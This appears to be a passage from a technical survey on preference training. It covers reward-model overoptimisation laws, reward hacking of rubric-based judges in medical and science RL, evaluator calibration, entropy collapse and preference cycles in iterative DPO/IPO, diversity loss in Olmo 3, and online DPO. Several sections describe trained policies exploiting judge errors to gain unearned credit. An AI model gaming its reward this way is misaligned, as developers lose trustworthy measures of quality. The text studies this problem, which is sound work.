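Human judgements are too expensive to collect throughout a training run, so Gao and colleagues replaced humans with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as their gold evaluator. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the team trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those labels. They then optimised against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling in some experiments and PPO in others.

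Gold scores rose and then fell. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ as the distance from the original policy, two formulas fitted the curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants that differ between the two methods, and this $\beta$ is not the KL penalty coefficient. The first curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, for example, the peak is at a KL divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt, and the gain falls to zero by a divergence of 25. The second curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it still fit when they tested it up to $n = 60{,}000$.

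The proxy's score rises roughly in proportion to $d$, and Gao and colleagues interpret the amount by which $\alpha$ falls short of that slope as the effect of ordinary selection of noise. They attribute the $\beta$ term, which eventually lowers the gold score, mainly to responses outside the reward model's training distribution. This is an interpretation, not the result of a separate experiment, but it fits the finding that larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, while in reinforcement learning a single $\alpha$ worked for every size.

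More data also helped, but only if it was new. Four passes over the same comparisons gave the same gold score as one pass, whereas one pass over four times as many comparisons gave a substantially higher score. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence and its proxy-gold gap was nearly identical. A KL penalty acted like early stopping and didn't improve the gold score at any given KL divergence, though the team warned that this result could depend on their settings.

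The formula also roughly predicts the effect of replacing the reward model during training. If $k$ successive reward models each cover an equal share of the distance, and the constants stay the same, the final gold score rises by $\beta d \log k$. With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.3$ and $d = 10$, four reward models would raise it from 3.1 to 7.3. The improvement comes entirely from the $\beta$ term, so the loss to ordinary selection remains. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and it must fail for large $k$ because the predicted gain grows without limit.

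In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO and similar losses. With GPT-4's win rates as the gold score, its error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. They also tried correcting the training objective for length, since longer answers are a familiar exploit. The correction changed the trade-off between win rate and divergence but did not remove the overoptimisation, and may have made it worse.

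Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues filled that gap with the logarithmic law described in the last section. The logarithm comes from selection, because a set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ responses, and the expected quality of the best of $2M$ random draws grows only as $\sqrt{\log M}$.

Newer evaluators are often language models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found them a less stable source of rewards than judges that answer immediately. Across eight matched configurations, policies trained against immediate-answer judges lost an average of 60 Elo points (Elo is the rating system used in chess) between their peak and the end of training, while those trained against reasoning judges lost 130. The comparison doesn't isolate reasoning, because the immediate-answer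 judges learned by imitation and the reasoning judges by reinforcement learning. In one exception, the smallest policy reached a higher peak with a reasoning judge. Still, the judge checkpoint that judged best did not always train the best policy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the same reversal, with reasoning judges ahead on validation tests but often behind once a policy trains against them. Accuracy on a fixed test set covers only the responses in that set, and training leads the policy to produce others.

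### Misapplied rubrics and incomplete rubrics

Rubric-based scoring can fail even though specific criteria seem to leave less room for error than one overall score. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, May 2026) distinguishes two ways this can happen. The judge may give credit for a criterion that the response doesn't meet, or the rubric may omit something that matters, in which case even a perfect judge would reward the wrong thing.

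The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. The four main runs differed only in the subject and in whether the reward came from a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A reference panel of three other models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) scored the same responses with the same rubrics but was not used in training.

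Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. They defined the exploitation rate as the share of these criteria, weighted by rubric value, that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
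| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the weak-judge medical run, the panel would not have given roughly two-thirds of the new credit the policy was receiving. The judge's 83% agreement before training was little help in predicting this, because it was measured across all criteria on the untrained model's responses, while the exploitation rate covers only credit newly gained in training. The exploitation rate rose similarly for larger policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge kept nearly all of its gain.

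The wrong credits fell into three groups of similar size. The judge gave credit when the response met only part of a multi-part criterion (36%), treated something unstated as stated (35%), or accepted a loose match for the precise claim (29%). These proportions hardly changed during training and were nearly the same for both judges, although the weak one made about seven times as many errors. That looks more like selection than distribution shift, because the policy seems to have triggered more and more of the errors its judge was already prone to, rather than new kinds.

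In the second test, the panel compared the trained model with the original, with and without the rubric. The panel favoured the medical model trained with the strong judge on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but favoured the original on 78.4% when it did not. The same three models made both sets of comparisons, so a weak judge can't explain the reversal. On seven-point scales, completeness improved by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

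The weighting of the rubrics may explain this. Criteria that reward a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight. Only 8.6% went to criteria that check whether claims are true or penalise unwanted content. During training, the share of criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. The responses became longer, made more claims and got more of them wrong. This is a correlation, and the team did not retrain with a rebalanced rubric to see if the problem went away.

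Training with a stronger judge reduced the drop in overall quality but did not eliminate it. The drop, as judged without a rubric, shrank from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Even the best case, the science model trained with the stronger judge, won only 37.6% of comparisons with the model it started from.

The exact sizes are uncertain, partly because each configuration ran only once. Without a rubric, the judges had to score conciseness and relevance separately and mark down long answers with errors, so a different prompt might have produced a smaller reversal. The strong training judge also agreed with medical experts about as well as the panel members did, so some of its "wrong" credits may be reasonable disagreements.

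Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no panel. They have the policy write responses with the rubric in its instructions, then measure how much less probable those responses are when the rubric is absent. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to satisfy the rubric without being shown it. Within each run, this measure correlated at 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's reward, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other, whereas the training judge's score kept rising until the end or close to it. But the measure has the same omissions as the rubric and can't detect the second kind of failure.

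### Calibration, ranking and the limits of rescaling

An obvious response to inaccurate evaluator scores is to recalibrate them. An evaluator that outputs probabilities is calibrated if its scores match how often answers are correct, so that about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are correct. A common measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). It groups answers into bins by score, then averages the gap between the mean score and the share of correct answers in each bin, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it.

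Ranking accuracy depends only on the order of a judge's scores. One measure of it, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. If a policy is right 72% of the time, a judge that gives every answer 0.72 is perfectly calibrated but cannot rank the answers. Ranking can also be perfect when calibration is poor, as when a judge gives every correct answer 0.52 and every incorrect one 0.51.

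The usual ways of recalibrating scores apply an increasing function $f$ to all of them. If a response $y^*$ has the highest score, then for every other response $y$

$$\hat{r}(x,y^*) \geq \hat{r}(x,y) \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; f(\hat{r}(x,y^*)) \geq f(\hat{r}(x,y))$$

and $y^*$ still has the highest score afterwards. Suppose a story that exploits the judge scores 0.95 and the best honest story scores 0.90. A standard correction called Platt scaling might reduce these to 0.62 and 0.52, which may be much better estimates on average, but the exploit still wins. Gao and colleagues note that their own recalibration had no effect at all on best-of-n sampling for this reason. GRPO's normalisation within each group likewise cancels any added constant or multiplication by a positive number.

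Other rescalings can change how strongly training favours high-scoring outputs. Suppose the trick story scores 10, an honest one scores 4.6, and both are equally likely at the start. A policy that exactly solves the KL-penalised objective with a penalty strength of 1 would write the trick story about 220 times as often. If a logistic function first maps the scores to between 0 and 1, they become 0.99995 and 0.990, and the preference almost disappears. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that bounded and centred rewards curb reward hacking. But the logistic function would also remove almost all the reward for a real improvement from 4.6 to 5.6, and the trick story would still score higher. To rank the honest story first, the evaluator needs information about the two stories beyond their scores.

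### A fixed judge that stayed accurate

A frozen evaluator doesn't always fail. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (November 2026), Agnihotri and Kapoor trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems with a judge of about 26 billion parameters, built by their company, FuturixAI. Given a problem and a solution, but not the reference answer, the judge estimates the probability that the final answer is correct. The researchers fitted two calibration parameters on 1,024 labelled solutions from four other models and then froze the judge.

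Training ran for 100 steps of 256 solutions each. A program also checked each solution against the answer key, but these results did not influence training, so they served as an exact gold evaluator. Over the run, the judge had a calibration error of 0.074 and an AUROC of 0.956. The average reward it gave stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout, so the gap did not widen and the judge was, if anything, slightly too strict.

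The policy's accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, also rose, from 72.2% to 76.8%. A policy trained on the answer key reached 76.9%, and one trained on random rewards reached 72.8%. The random-reward control matters because other researchers have found that models in this family can improve at mathematics even with meaningless rewards.

It is less clear that calibration was the cause. The researchers also tested a more conventional judge, which used the same underlying model and calibration procedure but took its probabilities from the model's ordinary next-token predictions. Its calibration error was nearly twice as large, at 0.141, yet it undervalued the policy's answers and showed no runaway gap either. The policy trained with it scored 75.5%, too close to 76.8% for a single run to distinguish them.

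The task probably helped both judges. Whether a final answer is correct is a narrow question and exactly what the developers want to know, so this reward can't omit conciseness or relevance in the way a medical rubric can. If a judge can work out the answer itself, which may be possible, its verdict depends less on whether the solution resembles those it has seen before, and more persuasive writing doesn't make a wrong answer right. The judge was also about 15 times the size of the policy, which must have made it harder to fool. The run was short, too. In the weak-judge medical experiment, HealthBench scores were still rising at step 100, although steps in the two experiments are not directly comparable.

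Even when answers are checkable, the judge has to be able to check them. In a separate test on solutions from other models, answers that this judge's uncalibrated readout scored above 0.9 were correct 87% of the time in mathematics but only 74% of the time in programming. Tests can verify a program exactly, but this judge reads the code without running it and can miss an edge case.

In a second experiment, Agnihotri and Kapoor found a milder version of the same failure on 1,758 harder mathematics problems, which the original policy usually got wrong. The judge gave these solutions an average probability of 0.28, though only 17% were correct, and its AUROC fell to 0.89. It accepted 9% to 10% of wrong answers throughout, so the policy does not seem to have been exploiting it. The change in prompts was enough to miscalibrate the judge. The researchers suggest refitting the two parameters on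 about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems, which should bring the average probability close to the true share of correct answers but would not change how the judge ranks them.

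## How training on a model's own outputs can narrow them or make them oscillate

The theory of on-policy training described earlier assumes that the reference model stays fixed and that one consistent set of scores explains every preference. If the reference moves with the policy, training can narrow the outputs until the policy writes almost the same response every time. If the preferences are inconsistent, the policy can keep switching between different kinds of responses.

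The usual measure of variety is entropy, $H(\pi) = -\sum_i \pi_i \log \pi_i$, where $\pi_i$ is the probability of response $i$. Two equally likely bear stories have an entropy of 0.69 and an effective number of stories, $e^H$, of 2. If the probability of one story rises to 99%, the entropy drops to 0.056 and the effective number to 1.06. Researchers call such a drop entropy collapse.

### How comparisons lose their signal

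Song calls the decline in diversity during iterative training a "degenerate cycle". A loss function that contrasts winners with losers, such as DPO's, can quickly lower the policy's entropy, so the next candidates resemble each other. Even a perfect judge then finds little difference between them, so the next update gets little training signal.

The effect is visible in DPO's gradient for a single pair, where $m$ is again the gap between the implicit rewards:

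$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

The factor $1-\sigma(m)$ shrinks once the policy has learned the pair, but the bracket can shrink even if the policy has learned nothing, and it is zero when the winner and loser are the same text. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the size of the bracket is at most a pair-dependent constant times the distance between the model's internal representations of the two responses.

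Wang and colleagues also measured this convergence in Llama 3.1 8B. In each round, the model wrote seven responses to a prompt and scored them itself, and DPO trained it on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Over four rounds, the gap between these two responses in GPT-4o-mini's quality scores shrank by a factor of nine, and the model's internal representations of them became more alike. Some of this narrowing was desirable, because the worst of the seven responses was improving. But when they kept the gap from closing, mainly by taking losing responses from the original model, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 reached 29.4%, compared with 19.7% for the ordinary procedure using similar compute. Their method also changed where some of the winning responses came from, so the wider gap may not explain the whole improvement.

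GRPO loses its training signal when every response in a group gets the same score. It calculates a response's credit, or advantage, by subtracting the group's average score from the response's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. When all the scores are equal, the difference and the standard deviation are both zero. Implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so every advantage is zero. If a policy solves a problem 90% of the time and a checker awards 1 or 0, all the scores in a group of eight are equal 43% of the time. At 99% accuracy, that rises to 92%.

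A tie is harmless if the answers are all correct, but they may all be wrong. *Self-Improving Code Generation via Semantic Entropy and Behavioral Consensus* (2026) discards problems on which all the sampled programs behave identically, partly because a model stuck on one wrong behaviour provides nothing useful to learn from.

GRPO magnifies near-ties because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If three stories score 0.700 and a fourth scores 0.704, the advantages are −0.58 for the three and 1.73 for the fourth, the same as for scores of 0, 0, 0 and 1. If the 0.004 is noise in the reward model and the stories use different words, the policy moves towards the fourth story as strongly as if it were far better. *Controllable Spoken Dialogue Generation* (2026), which trains conversation partners for schoolchildren learning English, attributes entropy collapse under GRPO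 to marginal reward differences of this kind. The replies became similar in meaning and sentence structure, both across repeated samples and across turns of the same conversation.

Evaluators are also more likely to misjudge similar responses. *AIPO* (2024) found that winning and losing responses were much more alike when the model had written both (a similarity of 0.86), and that the reward model had difficulty ranking these pairs. The paper suggests that this is why iterative DPO made responses longer and less informative.

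A training loop can stall for reasons other than lost variety. *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* (2024) also reports that iterative DPO leveled off, but attributes this partly to the prompts. As the model improved, more problems became too easy, while it still produced no correct answers to the hardest ones to use as winners. Performance kept improving when each round used new problems. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) also finds that DPO learns little from nearly identical winners and losers, but that the quality of the winners matters more than that of the losers. A large quality gap between them may help mainly because it tends to come with better winners.

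### Narrowing without any preference

Training on a model's own samples can reduce entropy even if no response is better than another. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) proves that entropy falls in expectation during a form of iterative self-distillation, in which a model trains on its own latest outputs. Rewarding every sample equally makes likely responses more likely, but the theorem holds even when every sample gets a reward of −1, which should push down the most common responses most often.

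A policy with two equally likely stories shows why. It writes one, receives the penalty, and shifts to 45% for that story and 55% for the other, so the split becomes less even whichever story it wrote. Once the split is uneven, the penalty usually falls on the more common story and raises entropy a little, but occasionally it falls on the rarer one and lowers entropy a lot. The probabilities change by close to zero on average, but random movement of this kind still lowers entropy on average. GRPO avoids this drift when scores are exactly equal, because it makes no update. A noisy judge should bring the drift back, since noise also pushes the policy in random directions.

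A related problem, usually called model collapse, arises when developers repeatedly fine-tune models on model-written text without preference data. *No Model Required* (2026) summarises earlier findings that each generation loses more of the rare outputs, and that repeated self-distillation without real data ends in low-entropy text.

### How a 60/40 preference can become unanimous

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyse what happens when preference training repeats. They work mainly with Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), one of the DPO-like losses in the overoptimisation experiments described earlier. IPO doesn't assume that a score lies behind each preference. For one prompt with $K$ possible responses, let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that a judge prefers response $i$ to response $j$, and let $\mu$ be the distribution from which the compared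 responses come. IPO maximises the policy's win rate against responses from $\mu$, with the usual KL penalty:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{i\sim\pi,\;j\sim\mu}[P_{ij}] - \frac{1}{b}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The update strength $b$ is the reciprocal of the KL coefficient used earlier, so $b=5$ means the same as $\beta=0.2$. The exact solution is

$$\pi^*_i \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref},i}\; \exp\Big(b \sum_j P_{ij}\,\mu_j\Big)$$

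The sum is response $i$'s average win rate against opponents sampled from $\mu$, so the solution depends on the sampler even with unlimited data. The same is true of DPO unless the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

The choice of sampler can change which response ranks highest. Suppose story A beats B 55% of the time and C 60% of the time, while B beats C 95% of the time. If all three are equally common in the data, A's average win rate is 55% and B's is 63%, so IPO favours B even though A beats both of the others. If C makes up less than 12.5% of the samples, A ranks first. Fresh samples from a policy that has mostly stopped writing C would therefore correct the ranking. Chen and colleagues prove that whenever one response beats all the others, some sampler gives it the highest probability, but that no single sampler works for every set of preferences.

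To describe repeated training, they let both the reference and the sampler follow the current policy $\pi_t$:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{(t)} \propto \pi_t^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{1-\alpha}, \qquad \mu_t = \lambda\pi_t + (1-\lambda)\pi_0, \qquad \pi_{t+1,i} \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref},i}^{(t)}\exp\big(b\,(P\mu_t)_i\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ controls how far the reference follows the policy. At $\alpha=0$ the reference is fixed, and at $\alpha=1$ it resets to the current policy each round, as in iterative GRPO. The on-policy share $\lambda$ is the fraction of compared responses that come from the current policy, and the rest come from a fixed source $\pi_0$.

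Consider two bear stories, one of which readers prefer 60% of the time. Both start with equal probability, and the base reference $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is also uniform. The favourite's average win rate is always 0.1 higher than the other story's, so with $b=5$ each update adds 0.5 to its log-odds $L$, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

$$L_{t+1} = \alpha L_t + 0.5$$

| $\alpha$ | Long-run log-odds | Favourite's share of the output |
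|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 62% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 73% |
| 0.9 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 1 | Grows by 0.5 each round | Passes 99% in ten rounds and approaches 100% |

Readers' preferences are the same in all of these cases. With a fixed reference, the policy settles near their actual 60/40 split, but only because $b=5$ happens to produce that match. If the reference resets every round, each round applies the same mild preference again, until the policy almost never produces the story that 40% of readers prefer.

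If the process settles, the long-run formula gives the same final policy as a fixed reference with update strength $b/(1-\alpha)$ and the final sampling distribution. Setting $\alpha=0.9$ is therefore equivalent, in the long run, to cutting the KL coefficient from 0.2 to 0.02. A developer could keep every update small and still end up with a policy that a single run would reach only with a very weak KL penalty.

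Narrowing also makes later comparisons less informative. When the model writes one of the two stories 62% of the time, about 47% of random pairs contain both. At 99.3%, only 1.3% do, so a batch of 10,000 pairs contains about 130 useful comparisons. The equations leave out this effect because they treat the win rates as known exactly. In practice, a loop that had narrowed because of an early judging error would collect very little evidence of the mistake.

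### Why the on-policy share matters with more than two responses

$\lambda$ doesn't appear in the two-story calculation because the mix of opponents doesn't affect the favourite's lead. Its win rate is 0.1 higher than the other story's against either opponent. Against the favourite, the favourite wins 50% of the time and the other story wins 40%. Against the other story, the figures are 60% and 50%.

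With a third story, A's lead over B, the difference between their win rates, usually depends on which stories they are compared against. Suppose A and B are polished and C is sloppy. A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 95% of the time, and B beats C 93% of the time. A's lead is 0.10 against a polished story but only 0.02 against C, because both A and B nearly always beat C. If 90% of the original model's stories are like C, A's average lead against that model's stories is 0.028. Once the policy stops writing stories like C, on-policy sampling raises the lead to 0.10. Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this result for cases where a few good responses are much better than a long tail of poor ones.

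On-policy sampling can also raise entropy. The best story, A, leads the worst, C, by 0.53 when both are compared with B, but by only 0.45 when both are compared with A. A policy that samples mostly A therefore separates the two less and leaves slightly more probability on C. Whether this outweighs the narrowing depends on the preferences.

The theorem on collapse covers strongly transitive preferences, which means that the responses have a consistent order and that a win rate never falls when the distance in rank grows. All Bradley-Terry preferences qualify. For $\alpha<1$, the theorem says that the top response's probability eventually stays above

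$$1 - \frac{1}{\exp\!\left(\dfrac{b\lambda\delta}{2(1-\alpha)}\right)-1}$$

where $\delta$ is $1-\lambda$ times the smallest average lead between neighbouring responses against opponents from $\pi_0$. At $\alpha=1$, the policy converges to the top response alone and its entropy eventually falls in every round.

This lower bound is loose. For the two stories at $\alpha=0.9$ and $\lambda=0.5$, it is below zero, while the true long-run share is 99.3%. The bound contains the product $\lambda(1-\lambda)$, so it is most informative at $\lambda=0.5$ and gives no information about fully on-policy sampling. Chen and colleagues conclude that more on-policy sampling pushes the policy towards collapse, but the theorem supports this much less clearly than it supports the warnings about $\alpha$ and $b$.

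They also argue that a more diverse base reference can't fundamentally prevent concentration, because its influence fades over successive rounds. In the two-story case, that influence fades completely only at $\alpha=1$. Otherwise, the long-run value is $0.5/(1-\alpha)$ plus the base reference's own log-odds, although a large enough $b/(1-\alpha)$ will outweigh those log-odds.

### Preferences that go in a circle

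Suppose readers prefer a funny bear story to a sad one, a sad one to a scary one, and a scary one to a funny one, each 80% of the time. No ranking fits these preferences. If a judge always compares responses from the current policy, each update shifts the policy towards the story that beats the one it currently writes most often, so the most common story keeps changing.

In this rock-paper-scissors case, each story wins one matchup with probability $\tfrac12+a$ and loses the other with the same probability. Here $a=0.3$. If the base reference and $\pi_0$ are uniform, a policy that writes each story a third of the time stays where it is. But Chen and colleagues prove that a policy starting close to this even mixture spirals away from it if

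$$\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2 b^2 \lambda^2}{3} > 1$$

At $b=8$, $\alpha=0$ and $\lambda=1$, the left side is 1.92. Starting from a small lead for the funny story, the update produces these shares:

| Round | Funny | Sad | Scary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 33% | 26% | 42% |
| 2 | 22% | 40% | 38% |
| 8 | 69% | 11% | 19% |
| 9 | 16% | 6% | 78% |
| 10 | 3% | 75% | 22% |
| 11 | 68% | 29% | 3% |

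By round 8, the policy writes mostly one kind of story, but that kind changes in each of the next two rounds. A model saved after round 9 would write mostly scary stories, while one saved after round 10 would write mostly sad ones. Each version would look better than the previous one in a direct comparison.

A second theorem guarantees convergence from any starting policy if

$$\alpha + \frac{b\lambda}{2}\,\Big\|P-\tfrac12\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top\Big\|_2 < 1$$

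The matrix norm measures how far the preferences are from a tie in every matchup, and here it equals $a\sqrt{3}\approx0.52$. Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.4 reduces the left side to 0.83, so the policy must converge. The other 60% of opponents now come from the uniform source, against which all three stories win half the time, so the current favourite has less influence. From the same 40/30/30 start, the policy is within a tenth of a percentage point of an even mixture after ten rounds. For $\lambda$ between about 0.48 and 0.72, neither theorem determines what happens from every starting point.

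Other settings can also cause oscillation. At $\alpha=1$, any on-policy share above zero makes the even mixture unstable, however weak the updates are. DPO becomes unstable at a quarter of the update strength that IPO does, because its instability condition has $16a^2$ in place of $a^2$. In the example, an on-policy share of 0.4 makes IPO converge but is too high for DPO.

An 80% cycle is an extreme case. If every reader has a consistent ranking of the three stories, each reader can agree with at most two of the three preferences in the cycle, so the average win rate around it can't exceed two-thirds. A stronger cycle requires some readers to be inconsistent, for example by judging one pair on humour and another on suitability for children. With a fixed reference and the common setting $\beta=0.1$, even a two-thirds cycle would make DPO unstable once the on-policy share exceeds about 26%.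 This calculation assumes that training reaches the exact solution in every round, but real runs often stop earlier, which weakens the effective update.

### The HelpSteer simulations

Chen and colleagues tested their equations on HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset in which people scored 35,331 responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They took 7,497 prompts and chose four responses to each. For every pair of responses, they picked one of the five attributes at random and turned the difference in scores into a win rate with the logistic function. This produced one matrix of win rates per prompt, of which 4,924 were strongly transitive and 118 were cyclic. They left out the other 2,455, which were neither.

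They then ran 3,000 rounds of the update on each matrix from a uniform start. On the cyclic matrices, raising $\alpha$ or the product $b\lambda$ made the oscillations larger on average, though individual matrices varied widely. On the strongly transitive matrices, raising either pushed the final entropy sharply towards zero. With DPO, $\alpha$ had little effect on the oscillations, while $b$ and $\lambda$ affected them strongly.

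The main results don't isolate the effect of on-policy sampling, because Chen and colleagues fixed $\lambda$ at 0.5 and varied the product by changing $b$. When they varied the two separately, a larger $\lambda$ increased the oscillations but slightly raised the final entropy in the strongly transitive cases, for both IPO and DPO. There is therefore a stronger case for mixing in older responses to reduce oscillation than to prevent collapse.

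Each simulation redistributed probability among four fixed responses instead of training a language model, so the policy could not write anything new or carry a lesson from one prompt to another. People provided the ratings, but the cycles arose because the researchers randomly chose which attribute to use for each comparison. Scores on any single attribute always give a consistent ranking. The 118 matrices therefore show how the update behaves if a judge switches criteria between comparisons, but not how often human preferences are cyclic.

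### How much variety trained models lose

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured diversity at successive stages of training in Olmo 3, an open model family with published checkpoints. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt from the 7-billion-parameter models, across 15 tasks, and measured the average distance in meaning between responses to the same prompt.

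The Think models were trained on 2.3 million reasoning examples generated by two teacher models. The Instruct models started from the first Think checkpoint and were trained on more varied sources. Both went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, while the RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The changes below are percentages of the base model's diversity.

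| Models | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Not used | Not used | −7 | 93% |

In both of the full pipelines, most of the loss of diversity came from supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. DPO still reduced diversity substantially in the Instruct models. It had a much smaller effect in the Think models, perhaps because they had little diversity left to lose. Karouzos and colleagues also suggest that once a model has collapsed, DPO's winning and losing responses are both close to what it already writes, so the gradients are small, but they did not measure the gradients directly. The experiment didn't feed new preferences back into repeated rounds of DPO, so it is evidence that preference training can reduce diversity, but not for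 the whole cycle.

Kirk and colleagues found in 2024 that RLHF reduced variety both among responses to one prompt and across different prompts. Later studies disagreed about whether the loss of variety came from DPO, the reward stage or supervised fine-tuning. The Olmo 3 comparison helps explain the disagreement, because the share of lost variety that came from each stage varied with the training data, even though the sequence of methods was the same.

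The models' stories became less varied in meaning even as their vocabulary became more varied. On creative-writing prompts, a measure of vocabulary diversity rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the final Think model, while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A developer who checked only for repeated words would have missed this narrowing. A language-model judge still preferred the final models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

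*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) reports a similar loss of variety in stories beginning "Once upon a time". Instruction-tuned models varied attributes such as the setting much less than base models, and in most comparisons the larger instruction-tuned models varied them least. Asking for several stories at once did not restore the base model's variety.

Some of the lost diversity consists of mistakes, which are not worth preserving. To exclude these, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity again among correct responses only. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss remained, so most of it was real narrowing. The figure was 57% to 64% in mathematics, 38% on one programming test and less than 10% on another.

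When a model's correct answers become less varied, developers gain less from voting, which means sampling the model many times and taking the most common answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, voting raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points but the Think model's by only 0.4. The Think model was already right 93% of the time, which left less room to improve, but its 16 answers were also so alike that they added almost no independent evidence. RL-Zero's answers stayed more varied, and voting raised its accuracy by 22 to 26 points, though its accuracy on a single attempt was only 50% to 61%. On TruthfulQA, where many questions invite a common misconception, voting made every model less accurate because the most common answer was often the misconception.

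## Drawing new responses during training

A policy that learns only from stored pairs gets no feedback on what it has begun to write. Online preference training supplies that feedback by putting a sampling step inside the training loop:

1. Freeze a copy of the current policy, to act as the sampler.
2. Take a batch of prompts and have the sampler write $N$ responses to each.
3. Choose two of the responses to each prompt.
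4. Have the evaluator judge which of the two is better.
5. Update the policy on these pairs with DPO or a similar loss.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with new prompts. After every $s$ updates, copy the policy's weights into the sampler.

The procedure is online DPO when $s=1$ and offline DPO when the sampler never changes. Iterative DPO lies in between and usually trains on a whole dataset before each refresh. Steps 3 and 4 can also swap places. Scoring text with a reward model takes little compute, so developers often score all $N$ responses before forming a pair. With human judges, it makes more sense to choose the pair first and pay for one judgement.

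Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested a simple version in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*. At each training step, the policy, a small Google model called PaLM 2-XS, writes two responses to each prompt. The much larger PaLM 2-L judges each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the first position, and the policy is then updated. On Reddit summaries, human raters preferred the online policy to an offline DPO policy in 64% of comparisons, preferred the offline policy in 8%, and rated the rest as ties. The offline policy's win rate dropped sharply after about 3,500 steps, while the online policy's kept rising. The policies differed in the source of their labels as well as the freshness of their responses, since people labelled the offline data and PaLM 2-L labelled the online data. The online run also used about 1.5 million judgements (12,000 steps of 128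 prompts each), far more than most developers could buy from people.

### How often to refresh the sampler

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) varied $s$ while training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO. For mathematics, each preference pair combined a random correct answer with a random incorrect one. For general chat, each pair combined the responses that a frozen reward model scored highest and lowest.

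| Sampler refreshed | MATH500 accuracy | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Never | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| Every 100 steps | 58.9% | Too unstable |
| Every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Every 5 steps | Not reported | 78.7% |
| Every step | 58.7% | 83.1% |

Refreshing the sampler occasionally worked nearly as well as refreshing it at every step, and both worked much better than never refreshing it. The differences among the refreshed maths runs were about the size of the standard errors. The offline run used the same pipeline with a fixed sampler, which makes it a fairer control than reusing one batch of pairs for several passes.

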